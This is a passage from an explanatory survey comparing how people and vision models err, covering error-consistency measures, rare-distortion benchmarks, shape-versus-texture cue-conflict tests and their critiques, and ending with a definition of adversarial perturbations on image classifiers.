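Unequal accuracy cannot be the main reason people and models make different errors. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) lists scores on this benchmark for ViT-L, a vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures. Its average accuracy was 0.73, against 0.72 for people, so its overall accuracy would have allowed a κ close to 1. Its actual κ with people was 0.21, about half the 0.43 between people. ResNet-50 also had a κ of 0.21, with an accuracy of only 0.56. An average over 17 datasets can hide large mismatches in single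 conditions, but matching people's overall accuracy clearly did not make ViT-L's errors match theirs.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

A model trained on billions of web pictures has probably seen blurred and noisy ones, so a high score on such distortions may come from practice. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that hardly ever occur online. LAION is a huge collection of captioned web pictures on which many CLIP models train. Simple keyword searches of LAION found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C, an older benchmark of noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage. The difference between LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40 on a standard statistical measure, compared with about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

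The six distortions are:

- *Mosaic*: other pictures of a similar colour replace each tile of the image.
- *Vertical lines*: short, bent vertical strokes replace the image's details.
- *Glitched*: blocks of the image move sideways and its colours separate.
- *Luminance checkerboard*: alternate squares of a grid become brighter or darker.
- *Geometric shapes*: hundreds of circles, stars and squares cover the image.
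- *Stickers*: hundreds of small patches from other pictures cover the image.

Each distortion has five strengths, from easy to nearly impossible. The benchmark applies all of them to 273 pictures in each of 16 categories, which gives about 131,000 images.

Nineteen students took part, giving 11,400 answers. Each saw 600 images, 300 with each of two distortions. The images stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, far longer than in the earlier experiments, and students earned a bonus for high scores. Li and colleagues also tested 58 vision models and two chat models. Some of the results, in per cent correct:

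| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
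| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

Nobody saw all six distortions, so the "best person" row combines the top scores of different people. The best models still beat this composite by 12 points on average. Nearly all of their lead comes from the last three distortions. On the first three, the best person and the best model were close, and on mosaics the best person was ahead.

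The lead on stickers may come from the background. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the mildest strength and 92% at the strongest, and Li and colleagues suggest that some models use whatever remains visible around it. A vision transformer's score on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4% after it trained on pictures with the same distortions, so the covered pictures do contain usable information.

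Li and colleagues report κ values between models and people of 0 to 0.4 in their text, but 0.15 to 0.45 in their chart caption. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more humanlike. The κ values alone are weak evidence for this conclusion. Only one person saw each image, so κ between people can't be calculated for comparison. On some distortions, κ is also forced to be low because models and people differ so much in accuracy. On the luminance checkerboard, EVA-G was right 97.2% of the time and the average person 53.1%, so their κ over those images could not exceed 0.06. The differences in accuracy are better evidence, because a model that recognises twice as many objects behind geometric shapes as people do must be using information that people miss or ignore.

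### Imagen's humanlike errors

The model with the most humanlike errors in 2023 was Imagen, which Google built to generate pictures from text. To use it as a classifier, Jaini and colleagues added random noise to a test picture and had Imagen remove it, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this for each of the 16 categories and chose the one whose prompt gave the reconstruction closest to the original.

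Imagen's error consistency with people (κ) on the model-vs-human benchmark was 0.31, the highest reported at the time. When its answer to a cue-conflict image matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 99% of the time. This rate, called shape bias, averages 96% for people and is 21% for ResNet-50.

These results bore on whether the brain uses an internal model of how objects produce images. It would need one if, as Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the 19th century, it works out what probably caused the signals from the eyes. A standard classifier has no such model, since it learns only to go from image to label. If a generative model made the most humanlike errors, that might be a sign that human vision is generative too.

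Jaini and colleagues thought that learning to remove noise might teach a model to rely on an image's coarse structure. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on noisy pictures. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, or to 78% if the test pictures were noisy as well. But its errors did not become much more humanlike. Their agreement with people's errors (κ) rose from 0.21 to 0.24 when only the training pictures were noisy, and fell to 0.18 when the test pictures were noisy too.

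The other generative models also gave reason for doubt. Stable Diffusion had a κ of 0.26 with people and Parti had 0.23, both below the 0.28 of a CLIP model that does not generate pictures. The team also tested Imagen on smaller pictures than the other two. The version in the experiment works on images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they shrank every test picture to that size, compared with 256 by 256 for Parti and 512 by 512 for Stable Diffusion.

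### What blurring does to a CLIP model

Shrinking or blurring a picture removes its fine detail, an effect called *low-pass filtering*. To test whether this could explain Imagen's results, Wolff and colleagues filtered the input of OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an openly available CLIP model that does not generate pictures. They either shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again, or blurred it, without retraining the model. The table gives their results, along with those for ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer that held the record for shape bias before Imagen.

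| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, optimised filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Shrinking the images was enough to raise the CLIP model's κ above Imagen's, and blurring them raised it slightly further. Both changes made the model less accurate. As the blurring got stronger, shape bias kept rising, but κ peaked and then fell. The same treatment raised κ and shape bias for almost all the other models the team tried. Earlier researchers had instead trained networks on blurred images, and those networks' κ stayed well below 0.2.

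This is good evidence that Imagen's κ does not depend on the model being generative. The evidence is less complete for shape bias, because Stable Diffusion and Parti had shape biases of 93% and 92% even though their input was not shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Both models compress a picture into a code before processing it, which may also discard fine detail, but Wolff and colleagues did not test either one.

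The optimised filter in the last row came from a search for the highest κ. The search could strengthen or weaken each level of detail separately, and the resulting filter kept mainly the coarse structure. The team fitted the filter's 12,544 adjustable numbers to fewer than 12,000 images and scored it on those same images, so its κ of 0.38 is probably a little too high. They also chose the strength of the ordinary blur by its results on the benchmark, but that meant adjusting only one number.

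### What people can see in 200 milliseconds

Blurring may work because people in these experiments do not receive all the fine detail either. The eye's optics blur the image slightly, and the first stages of visual processing remove more. Researchers measure the combined effect by finding the faintest stripes a person can detect at each stripe width, which gives the *contrast sensitivity function*. When a pattern appears only briefly, people become relatively worse at detecting fine stripes.

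Wolff and colleagues used measurements from 1979 to calculate this function for a picture shown for 200 milliseconds at the size used in model-vs-human. The blur that most resembled it had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that had given the highest κ. When they used the human function as the filter, the CLIP model's κ was 0.365. This result is stronger evidence than the optimised filter's, because the function came from separate experiments on striped patterns.

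Some of the disagreement between people and models comes from different input. The CLIP model's κ with people rose from 0.28 on the original pictures to 0.365 with the human filter, while the κ between people was 0.43. By this measure, the filter closed a little over half the gap. Unequal accuracy explains little of the gap, since the original accuracies of 0.78 and 0.72 would have allowed a κ as high as 0.84.

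Matching the input may not explain all of the improvement, though, because blurring also prevents a model from using fine textures. If people could see some of those textures but relied on outlines anyway, the original model had a different strategy from theirs, and the blur stopped the model from using it. A test with longer viewing times could help separate the two explanations, because people would see more detail. Wolff and colleagues decided against one, partly because of the shortage of errors described earlier and partly because people would have time to move their eyes.

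### The best possible score

A model's κ with people can exceed the 0.43 between people, as the earlier example of three observers showed. To find out by how much, Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest κ that any set of answers could have with the people in model-vs-human. They rewrote the formula for κ as

κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq),

where p is the model's accuracy, q is the person's accuracy, and r is the share of images that both get right. For a given p and q, only r can vary. A model that gets a fixed number of images right will therefore have the highest average κ if those are, roughly speaking, the images that most people got right. The team worked out the best choice for every possible number of right answers in each condition, then combined the conditions.

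The result is a *frontier*, a curve that gives the highest possible κ at each level of accuracy. It peaks at a κ of 0.674, where accuracy is 0.67. Above that accuracy, the highest possible κ falls, so a model cannot maximize both accuracy and κ on this benchmark.

The peak is well above the κ between people because the best possible answers follow the majority, which leaves out most individual slips.

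No real model could be expected to reach 0.674, because the calculation uses the people's answers, and with only four to six people in a typical experiment, the majority depends partly on chance. But a model that shared people's strategy and made no random slips should score above 0.43. As a rough estimate, if each person's results consist of a shared pattern of right and wrong answers plus independent slips, a model that reproduced the shared pattern exactly would have a κ of about √0.43, or 0.66, with each person. The human filter closed only about a quarter of the gap to that target. Different input therefore accounts for between about a quarter and a little over half of the disagreement, depending on how much of people's disagreement with each other is random.

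### Comparing models at the same level of difficulty

An average over all of model-vs-human mixes pictures that people recognise easily with pictures they can barely make out. Xu and colleagues sorted the benchmark's conditions by how hard they were for people. They converted each accuracy a into ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%, and calculated

difficulty score = (average on distorted pictures − average on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures.

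A more negative score means a harder condition, which puts different distortions on one scale. A moderate blur and a filter that removes coarse structure can be equally hard even if they look nothing alike.

The scores fell into four groups, which the team called reference, near, far and extreme. People did no better than chance in the extreme group, so the team left it out when comparing models. Which categories people confused with one another depended more on how hard the condition was than on the type of distortion.

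The team then ranked 31 models by how closely their errors matched people's, using the average of κ and misclassification agreement (how often two observers give the same wrong answer) as a share of the same average between people. The ranking depended on the difficulty:

| | Closest to people | Furthest from people |
|---|---|---|
| Near (moderately hard) | models trained with text, convolutional networks | vision transformers |
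| Far (very hard) | models trained with text, vision transformers | convolutional networks |

Models trained with text, such as CLIP, did well at both levels. The κ between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and heavy noise.

Xu and colleagues take the change in ranking as a sign that the types of model rely on different features. Differences in accuracy may explain part of the change, because their method makes conditions equally hard for people but not for models. Vision transformers tend to be more accurate than convolutional networks on mildly distorted pictures, which can lower their maximum κ. On badly distorted pictures, the accuracy of convolutional networks can fall far below people's, which can also lower their maximum κ. The models also differed in their training data, so the results do not isolate the effect of design.

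No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. All of the models received the pictures without the extra blur that Wolff and colleagues used, so some of the remaining difference may again come from the input.

### Which categories get confused

Even if people and models received the same input and were equally accurate, they might still make different kinds of mistakes. Two studies from 2026 examine this using *confusion matrices*, tables that count how often an observer gives each answer to pictures of each category.

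In *Rate-Distortion Signatures of Generalization and Information Trade-off*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) treat an observer as a noisy communication channel that takes in the true category and puts out an answer. They estimate a penalty for every possible confusion, with smaller penalties for more frequent confusions. They then calculate the least information, in bits, that the answers would have to carry about the true categories to keep the average penalty below a given level. Repeating this for many levels gives a curve. Its slope shows how much more information is needed to reduce the average penalty, and its curvature shows how unevenly that amount changes along the curve.

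Across twelve kinds of distortion, people's curves had gentler slopes than those of the 18 models and were less uneven in most cases. CLIP's accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of people's, not a statistically significant difference, but its slope and curvature differed. Vision transformers as a group had about the same curvature as people.

The researchers interpret the gentler curves as a sign that human vision gets worse more gradually. That interpretation depends on their model of the observer, because they calculated each curve from a table of confusions in one condition instead of measuring it by making the pictures gradually worse. The method does show that the pattern of confusions can differ when accuracy is nearly the same.

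The second study, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026), measures whether observers confuse two categories more often in one direction than the other. For example, an observer may often call a bear a dog but hardly ever call a dog a bear. The study compares the two error rates for all 120 pairs of the 16 categories. *Breadth* is the share of pairs for which the two rates differ at all, and *strength* is the average difference among those pairs. If an observer calls 20% of bears dogs and 6% of dogs bears, the difference for that pair is 0.14.

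| | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixtures of noise | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People had many small imbalances, while the networks had fewer but much larger ones. The networks' wrong answers tended to fall into a few categories, which changed with the distortion. Training the networks on a single distortion or on mixtures of noise removed the large imbalances, but the remaining ones were still less widespread than people's.

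The result for breadth is less secure than the result for strength. Even a tiny difference between two rates counts towards breadth, so random slips across many categories would increase it, as would collecting more answers. The figures for people combine several observers, and Caglar and colleagues found that individuals had lower breadth than the group, which they attribute to the smaller number of answers. For strength, each person's average was between 0.024 and 0.043, while the averages for standard networks and for a third group, trained on a range of distorted pictures, were between 0.121 and 0.154. The standard networks did not differ significantly from people in accuracy, so their larger imbalances were not simply due to more errors.

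The team also tested the models, including CLIP, that had the most humanlike κ on model-vs-human. Combining all strengths of each distortion for this comparison raised the breadth for people to 0.923, while the models' breadth was 0.495. These models came closest to people in which images they got wrong, but their pattern of wrong answers was still different.

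## Shape against texture: the cue-conflict test

Comparing errors shows that people and models get different images wrong, but not which features they relied on. Cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, test this more directly because the answer shows whether the observer followed the shape or the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reported that people call this picture a cat, while standard networks call it an elephant.

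Before the cue-conflict test, many researchers assumed that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues first tested this with silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because drawings were unfamiliar, whether or not they relied on shape. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, which reduces this problem.

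### How the images are made

The images come from *style transfer*, which uses a convolutional network to blend two pictures. A program records which features the network detects in the first picture and where they appear. For the second picture, it records which features tend to occur together, regardless of where. It then adjusts a new image step by step until the image roughly matches both records, which gives it the contours of the first picture and the surface pattern of the second.

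The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. The animal textures showed skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so their textures were pictures of many bottles crowded together. The team kept only source pictures that all four networks in the study recognised.

These sources allow 7,680 pairings, from which the team made 1,280 images, five for each combination of a shape category and a texture category. In 80 of them the two categories are the same, so 1,200 contain a conflict. The score is

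shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), a ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%. Shape bias excludes the other 39.9% of answers, which matched neither cue, so the model's shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%.

### People and the first networks

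Ten people sorted the images by clicking on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues obtained these results:

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly like the first group. Those told to ignore the shape still often chose it, so how people understood the question doesn't fully explain their preference for shape.

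Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, created cue conflicts more simply, by filling 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object. One image was a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. The first answer from the network VGG-19 matched the shape for five images and the texture for four. It usually matched neither, as when the network classified an aeroplane with otter fur as a hatchet. VGG-19 assigned a higher probability to the texture label than to the shape label in 23 images, and the reverse in 17. The shape label was more probable for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

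VGG-19 also failed to name any of 20 glass figurines with its first answer. It labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". People easily recognize such figurines, even though the material doesn't match the animal.

In both studies, networks used shape much less than people did, but the results differ on how strongly networks prefer texture. VGG-19 would have a shape bias of 5/9, or 56%, on Baker and colleagues' images, compared with 17.2% for the similar VGG-16 on the style-transfer images. Nine answers are too few for a reliable score, and VGG-19 had to choose among 1,000 categories instead of 16. Still, the difference could mean that how the images are made affects the result.

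### What changes the score

The same network design can have a high or a low shape bias depending on its training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its texture no longer helped predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was more accurate than the standard network under almost every distortion the team tried, except blur. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its top-1 accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A network trained on both kinds of picture, then further on the ordinary ones alone, reached 76.7%.

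ImageNet training favours texture partly because small patches are often enough to get the label right. The team tested networks that could use only 9-by-9-pixel patches and had no information about how the patches fitted together. Their top-5 accuracy was 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 10.0% on the repainted ones.

Hermann and colleagues looked for other causes. Standard training uses random crops of each picture, which can cover as little as 8% of it and often cut off the object's outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. The team then trained the network for longer on larger random crops with distorted colours, blur and noise. Shape bias rose to 62.2%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The network now named the shape in 38.3% of the cue-conflict images, up from 11.7%, so it had become better at using shape as well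 as worse at using texture. Its accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

The design of these networks allows them to learn shape. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks directly on images with conflicting cues, the networks learned to name the shape at least as easily as the texture. The team could also extract more information about shape from the late layers of a network trained on ImageNet than its answers reflected.

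Larger models trained on more data, such as CLIP and ViT-22B, tend to score higher. These models differ from a standard ResNet-50 in data, size and design, so comparing their scores does not show which difference matters most. The score can also change without retraining, as it did when Wolff and colleagues blurred a CLIP model's input.

### Steering the score with words

A *vision-language model* passes the output of an image network to a large language model, which can answer questions about the picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed the cue-conflict images to a range of these models and asked which of the 16 categories best described each image. The models' shape bias was between 52.9% and 73.8%. Most had a higher shape bias than the CLIP image network that many of them contain, so the language model influences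 whether shape or texture decides the answer.

The team then asked the models explicitly for the shape or the texture, and used another language model to search for more effective prompts. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, prompts could lower shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Prompts for texture generally changed the answers more than prompts for shape. The search used the same images as the final test, so these figures may not carry over to other images.

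Instructions don't fully control which cue people use either. In the 2018 experiment, telling participants to ignore the shape lowered their shape bias from 96% to about 70%.

Prompts steer newer models well on some cue conflicts and poorly on others. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested seven other cue conflicts on recent open models. When two objects appeared side by side, prompts could make the models name the left or the right one almost every time. The models were harder to steer when an image blended one picture's coarse structure with another's fine detail, the conflict most similar to shape against texture. People followed the coarse structure in 79.5% of their answers and Gemma-4-12B in 44.1%. A prompt asking for the coarse structure raised the model's figure only to 56.5%.

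To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read each cue from the models' visual encoding. Several of the cues that were hard to elicit by prompting were also hard to read from the encoding, and a prompt can only select from information that reaches the language model. They had more success adding learned inputs to the image network, which steered the choice between coarse structure and fine detail, and between foreground and background, to 87–99%.

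### What the ratio hides

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how well a model recognises either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as for a model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A model's shape bias can also rise simply because it gets worse at recognising textures.

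Kim and colleagues produced this effect by storing the numbers inside ResNets less and less precisely, from 32 bits down to 2. The networks' ImageNet accuracy fell, but their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. By the team's measure, described below, the networks became worse at using both cues.

Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. When only the benchmark's categories counted, as is usual, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

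### Impure textures, busy backgrounds and icons

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the images and the human experiment. One is that the texture cue also contains shapes. A "clock" texture is made of clock faces, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised the outline of a small clock. Kim and colleagues found some support for this by comparing networks' accuracy category by category. Accuracy on the texture cue correlated with accuracy on pictures that contained only shape. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on line drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that the shape cue mostly tests local contours.

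Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background. A convolutional network pools evidence from every position, so it receives more evidence for the texture than for the shape. In a control experiment, the 2018 study confined the textures to silhouettes on a white background. The networks preferred texture less strongly there, even though the images lacked all the contours inside the object. Part of the texture bias in the original test therefore probably comes from the background. VGG-19's nearly even split on Baker and colleagues' filled silhouettes also supports this conclusion.

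The third objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but they did not repeat the cue-conflict test, so the size of any effect is unknown.

People may also have chosen the shape because the texture was hard to make out. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape in some cue-conflict images and the texture in others. Agreement among their answers, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. This may help explain why people found it so difficult to ignore the shape when told to.

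The human advantage with shape also appears without style transfer. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) rendered 120,000 images of 3D objects with substituted textures. People were much better than any of the networks at classifying the objects by shape. The gap was smaller when the images included shading and shadows than when only the outline revealed the shape, so tests that use outlines alone may overstate the human advantage.

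### Removing one cue at a time

A model may follow the texture in a conflict because the texture is more prominent, without needing it to recognise ordinary pictures. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed cues instead of setting them against each other. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and altered each in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into 9 squares and shuffled them.
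- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with 36 squares.
- To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw only one version of any picture, for 200 milliseconds. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and models kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
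|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when images were cut into 36 squares and shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that recognised objects mainly by texture should have stayed accurate. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and that the basic ResNet-50 relies mostly on local shape.

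The comparison between 80% and 28% depends on how thoroughly each alteration removes its cue. The team measured a nearly identical smoothing filter and found that it left about half of the fine variation in the pictures. Cutting a picture into squares also creates false edges, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

Comparing people and models on the same alteration is safer. On that comparison, the basic ResNet-50 does depend more on texture than people do, since it lost about 20% of its accuracy when the pictures were smoothed and people lost 2%. It also depends more on local shape than people do. With modern training, the same design kept more than twice as much accuracy after local shape was disrupted, and CLIP came close to people in every column. Some of this improvement may come from training methods that already alter square patches of the pictures.

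The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on aerial images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and that those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, to fix the problems with both the images and the score. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each category has 300 pictures, for 6,000 in all. The team extracted shape cues and texture cues separately, instead of blending two objects by style transfer, and inspected the results by eye.

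The new cues are much easier to recognise:

| | Cue-conflict images | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people on shape (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Agreement between people on texture (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Convolutional networks' accuracy on shape | 4% | 46% |
| Convolutional networks' accuracy on texture | 21% | 63% |

The score for each cue depends on where the model ranks that cue's correct label among all 1,000 categories. First place counts as 1, second place as 1/2 and hundredth place as 1/100. Averaging these scores over all images gives the model's shape *sensitivity* and texture *sensitivity*. Shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. The sensitivities are also needed to distinguish a model that recognises both cues from one that recognises neither.

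A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Adversarial training strongly raised shape preference on the cue-conflict images but had no significant effect on REFINED-BIAS. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

The benchmark measures how well a model recognises shape and texture separately, each in pure form and on different objects, so the figure of 0.49 does not mean that a ResNet-50 gives them equal weight in an ordinary photograph. Other object categories could produce a different balance. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods expected to increase the use of shape did so, which assumes that the expectations were right. The claim that the new cues are clearer has stronger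 support, because it is based on people's answers.

"Texture bias" is therefore a doubtful description of standard networks, since the size of the bias depends heavily on the images and the score. There is better evidence that these networks depend more than people do on local structure, meaning small contours and surface patterns. In 2018, Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of six silhouettes, including a camel and a violin. VGG-19 still had the right name among its top five answers for five of the six, while people who saw them for a second recognised 28%. When the researchers instead gave the original silhouettes jagged edges, people still recognised them but the network did not.

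Six objects and one network are a small sample, but the results agree with the basic ResNet-50's trouble with photographs cut into shuffled squares. Shuffling breaks up the small contours that Baker and colleagues had preserved. People do not always need the whole shape. They recognised almost all of the photographs cut into nine shuffled squares, probably because a face or a wheel was still visible in one of the squares.

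### Recognising an arrangement of parts

Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks of the time had no access to an object's global shape, but some newer models do have access to it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model can't identify the animal from any single piece, because every piece appears in both pictures.

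The team made the pairs with an image generator, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the program calculated a correction for each arrangement of the pieces, moved the second correction's pieces back to their places in the first arrangement, and combined the two corrections. The finished picture could show one animal in the first arrangement and the other animal in the second.

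A model's *configural shape score* is the share of pairs for which it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing gives a score of about 1.2%. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models and found that ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to the score:

| | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
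| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The best models came close to the human score. Networks that see only small patches stayed near chance, so the seams between the pieces do not reveal the answer. When the team restricted each patch in DINOv2's middle layers to information from its nearest neighbours, the score dropped sharply. Blocking only the nearest neighbours made almost no difference.

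Training on repainted pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Such training can therefore make a network follow shape more often when shape and texture conflict without making it better at combining parts into a whole. Across all the models, the correlation between shape bias and this score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

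A high score shows that a model can use the arrangement of parts when it has to, but the model may still rely on local patterns in ordinary pictures, where those are enough. Low scores are harder to interpret, because the test pictures look like paintings. SigLIP's training images from the web may include many paintings, while ImageNet's photographs include few. This could account for part of the difference between SigLIP's score and that of a network trained only on ImageNet.

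### A visual diet modelled on childhood

Babies see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world, while networks usually train on sharp pictures from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference contributes to the networks' weakness with shape. They used decades of measurements to work out how sharpness of vision and sensitivity to contrast and colour develop from birth to age 25. They then degraded a network's training pictures to match, starting with a newborn's vision and gradually improving it, and tested the network only on sharp pictures.

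A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million images had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The team chose three versions of the diet that balanced shape bias and accuracy differently. The mildest raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The middle one raised shape bias to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The strongest, chosen to favor shape bias at the expense of accuracy, reached a shape bias of 0.90, which is in the human range.

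Contrast mattered more than blur. In experiments that varied the three parts of the diet separately, contrast alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41. All three together raised it to 0.85. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong contrasts in a picture mostly trace an object's overall structure and weak ones mostly belong to its texture, so a network that cannot detect weak contrasts early in training has to learn from the structure.

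The network also gave fewer shape answers when the team showed it the pictures with the stages of development shuffled instead of in their natural order. Many of these comparisons used only one trained network per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

Shape bias can rise without a network getting better at recognising shapes, so another of the team's tests is more informative. It uses scenes whose elements together form a large abstract shape that people see easily. The network with the strongest diet named the shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for a normally trained ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on repainted pictures. Two chat models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, named it in 15.2% and 21.2%, even though they were prompted to look for a shape. The diet improved the detection of large shapes, but the network still missed nearly two-thirds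 of them.

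## Small perturbations that change a machine's answer

An *adversarial perturbation* alters a model's answer to an image but is so small that people barely notice it, whereas anyone can see that a cat with elephant skin is odd. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a famous case in which a network labels a panda "gibbon" after changes smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Such errors seem to be the clearest sign that networks and people see differently, though how good a sign they are depends on why the perturbations work and whether people are immune to them.

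### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a model assigns the probability p(k | x) to category k for an image x, and the correct category is c. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define an adversarial perturbation as a set of changes δ that meets two conditions:

the category with the highest p(k | x + δ) is not c, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

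Here ‖δ‖ is a *norm*, a measure of how large the change is, and ε is the limit on it. The most common norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The usual limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the full range.

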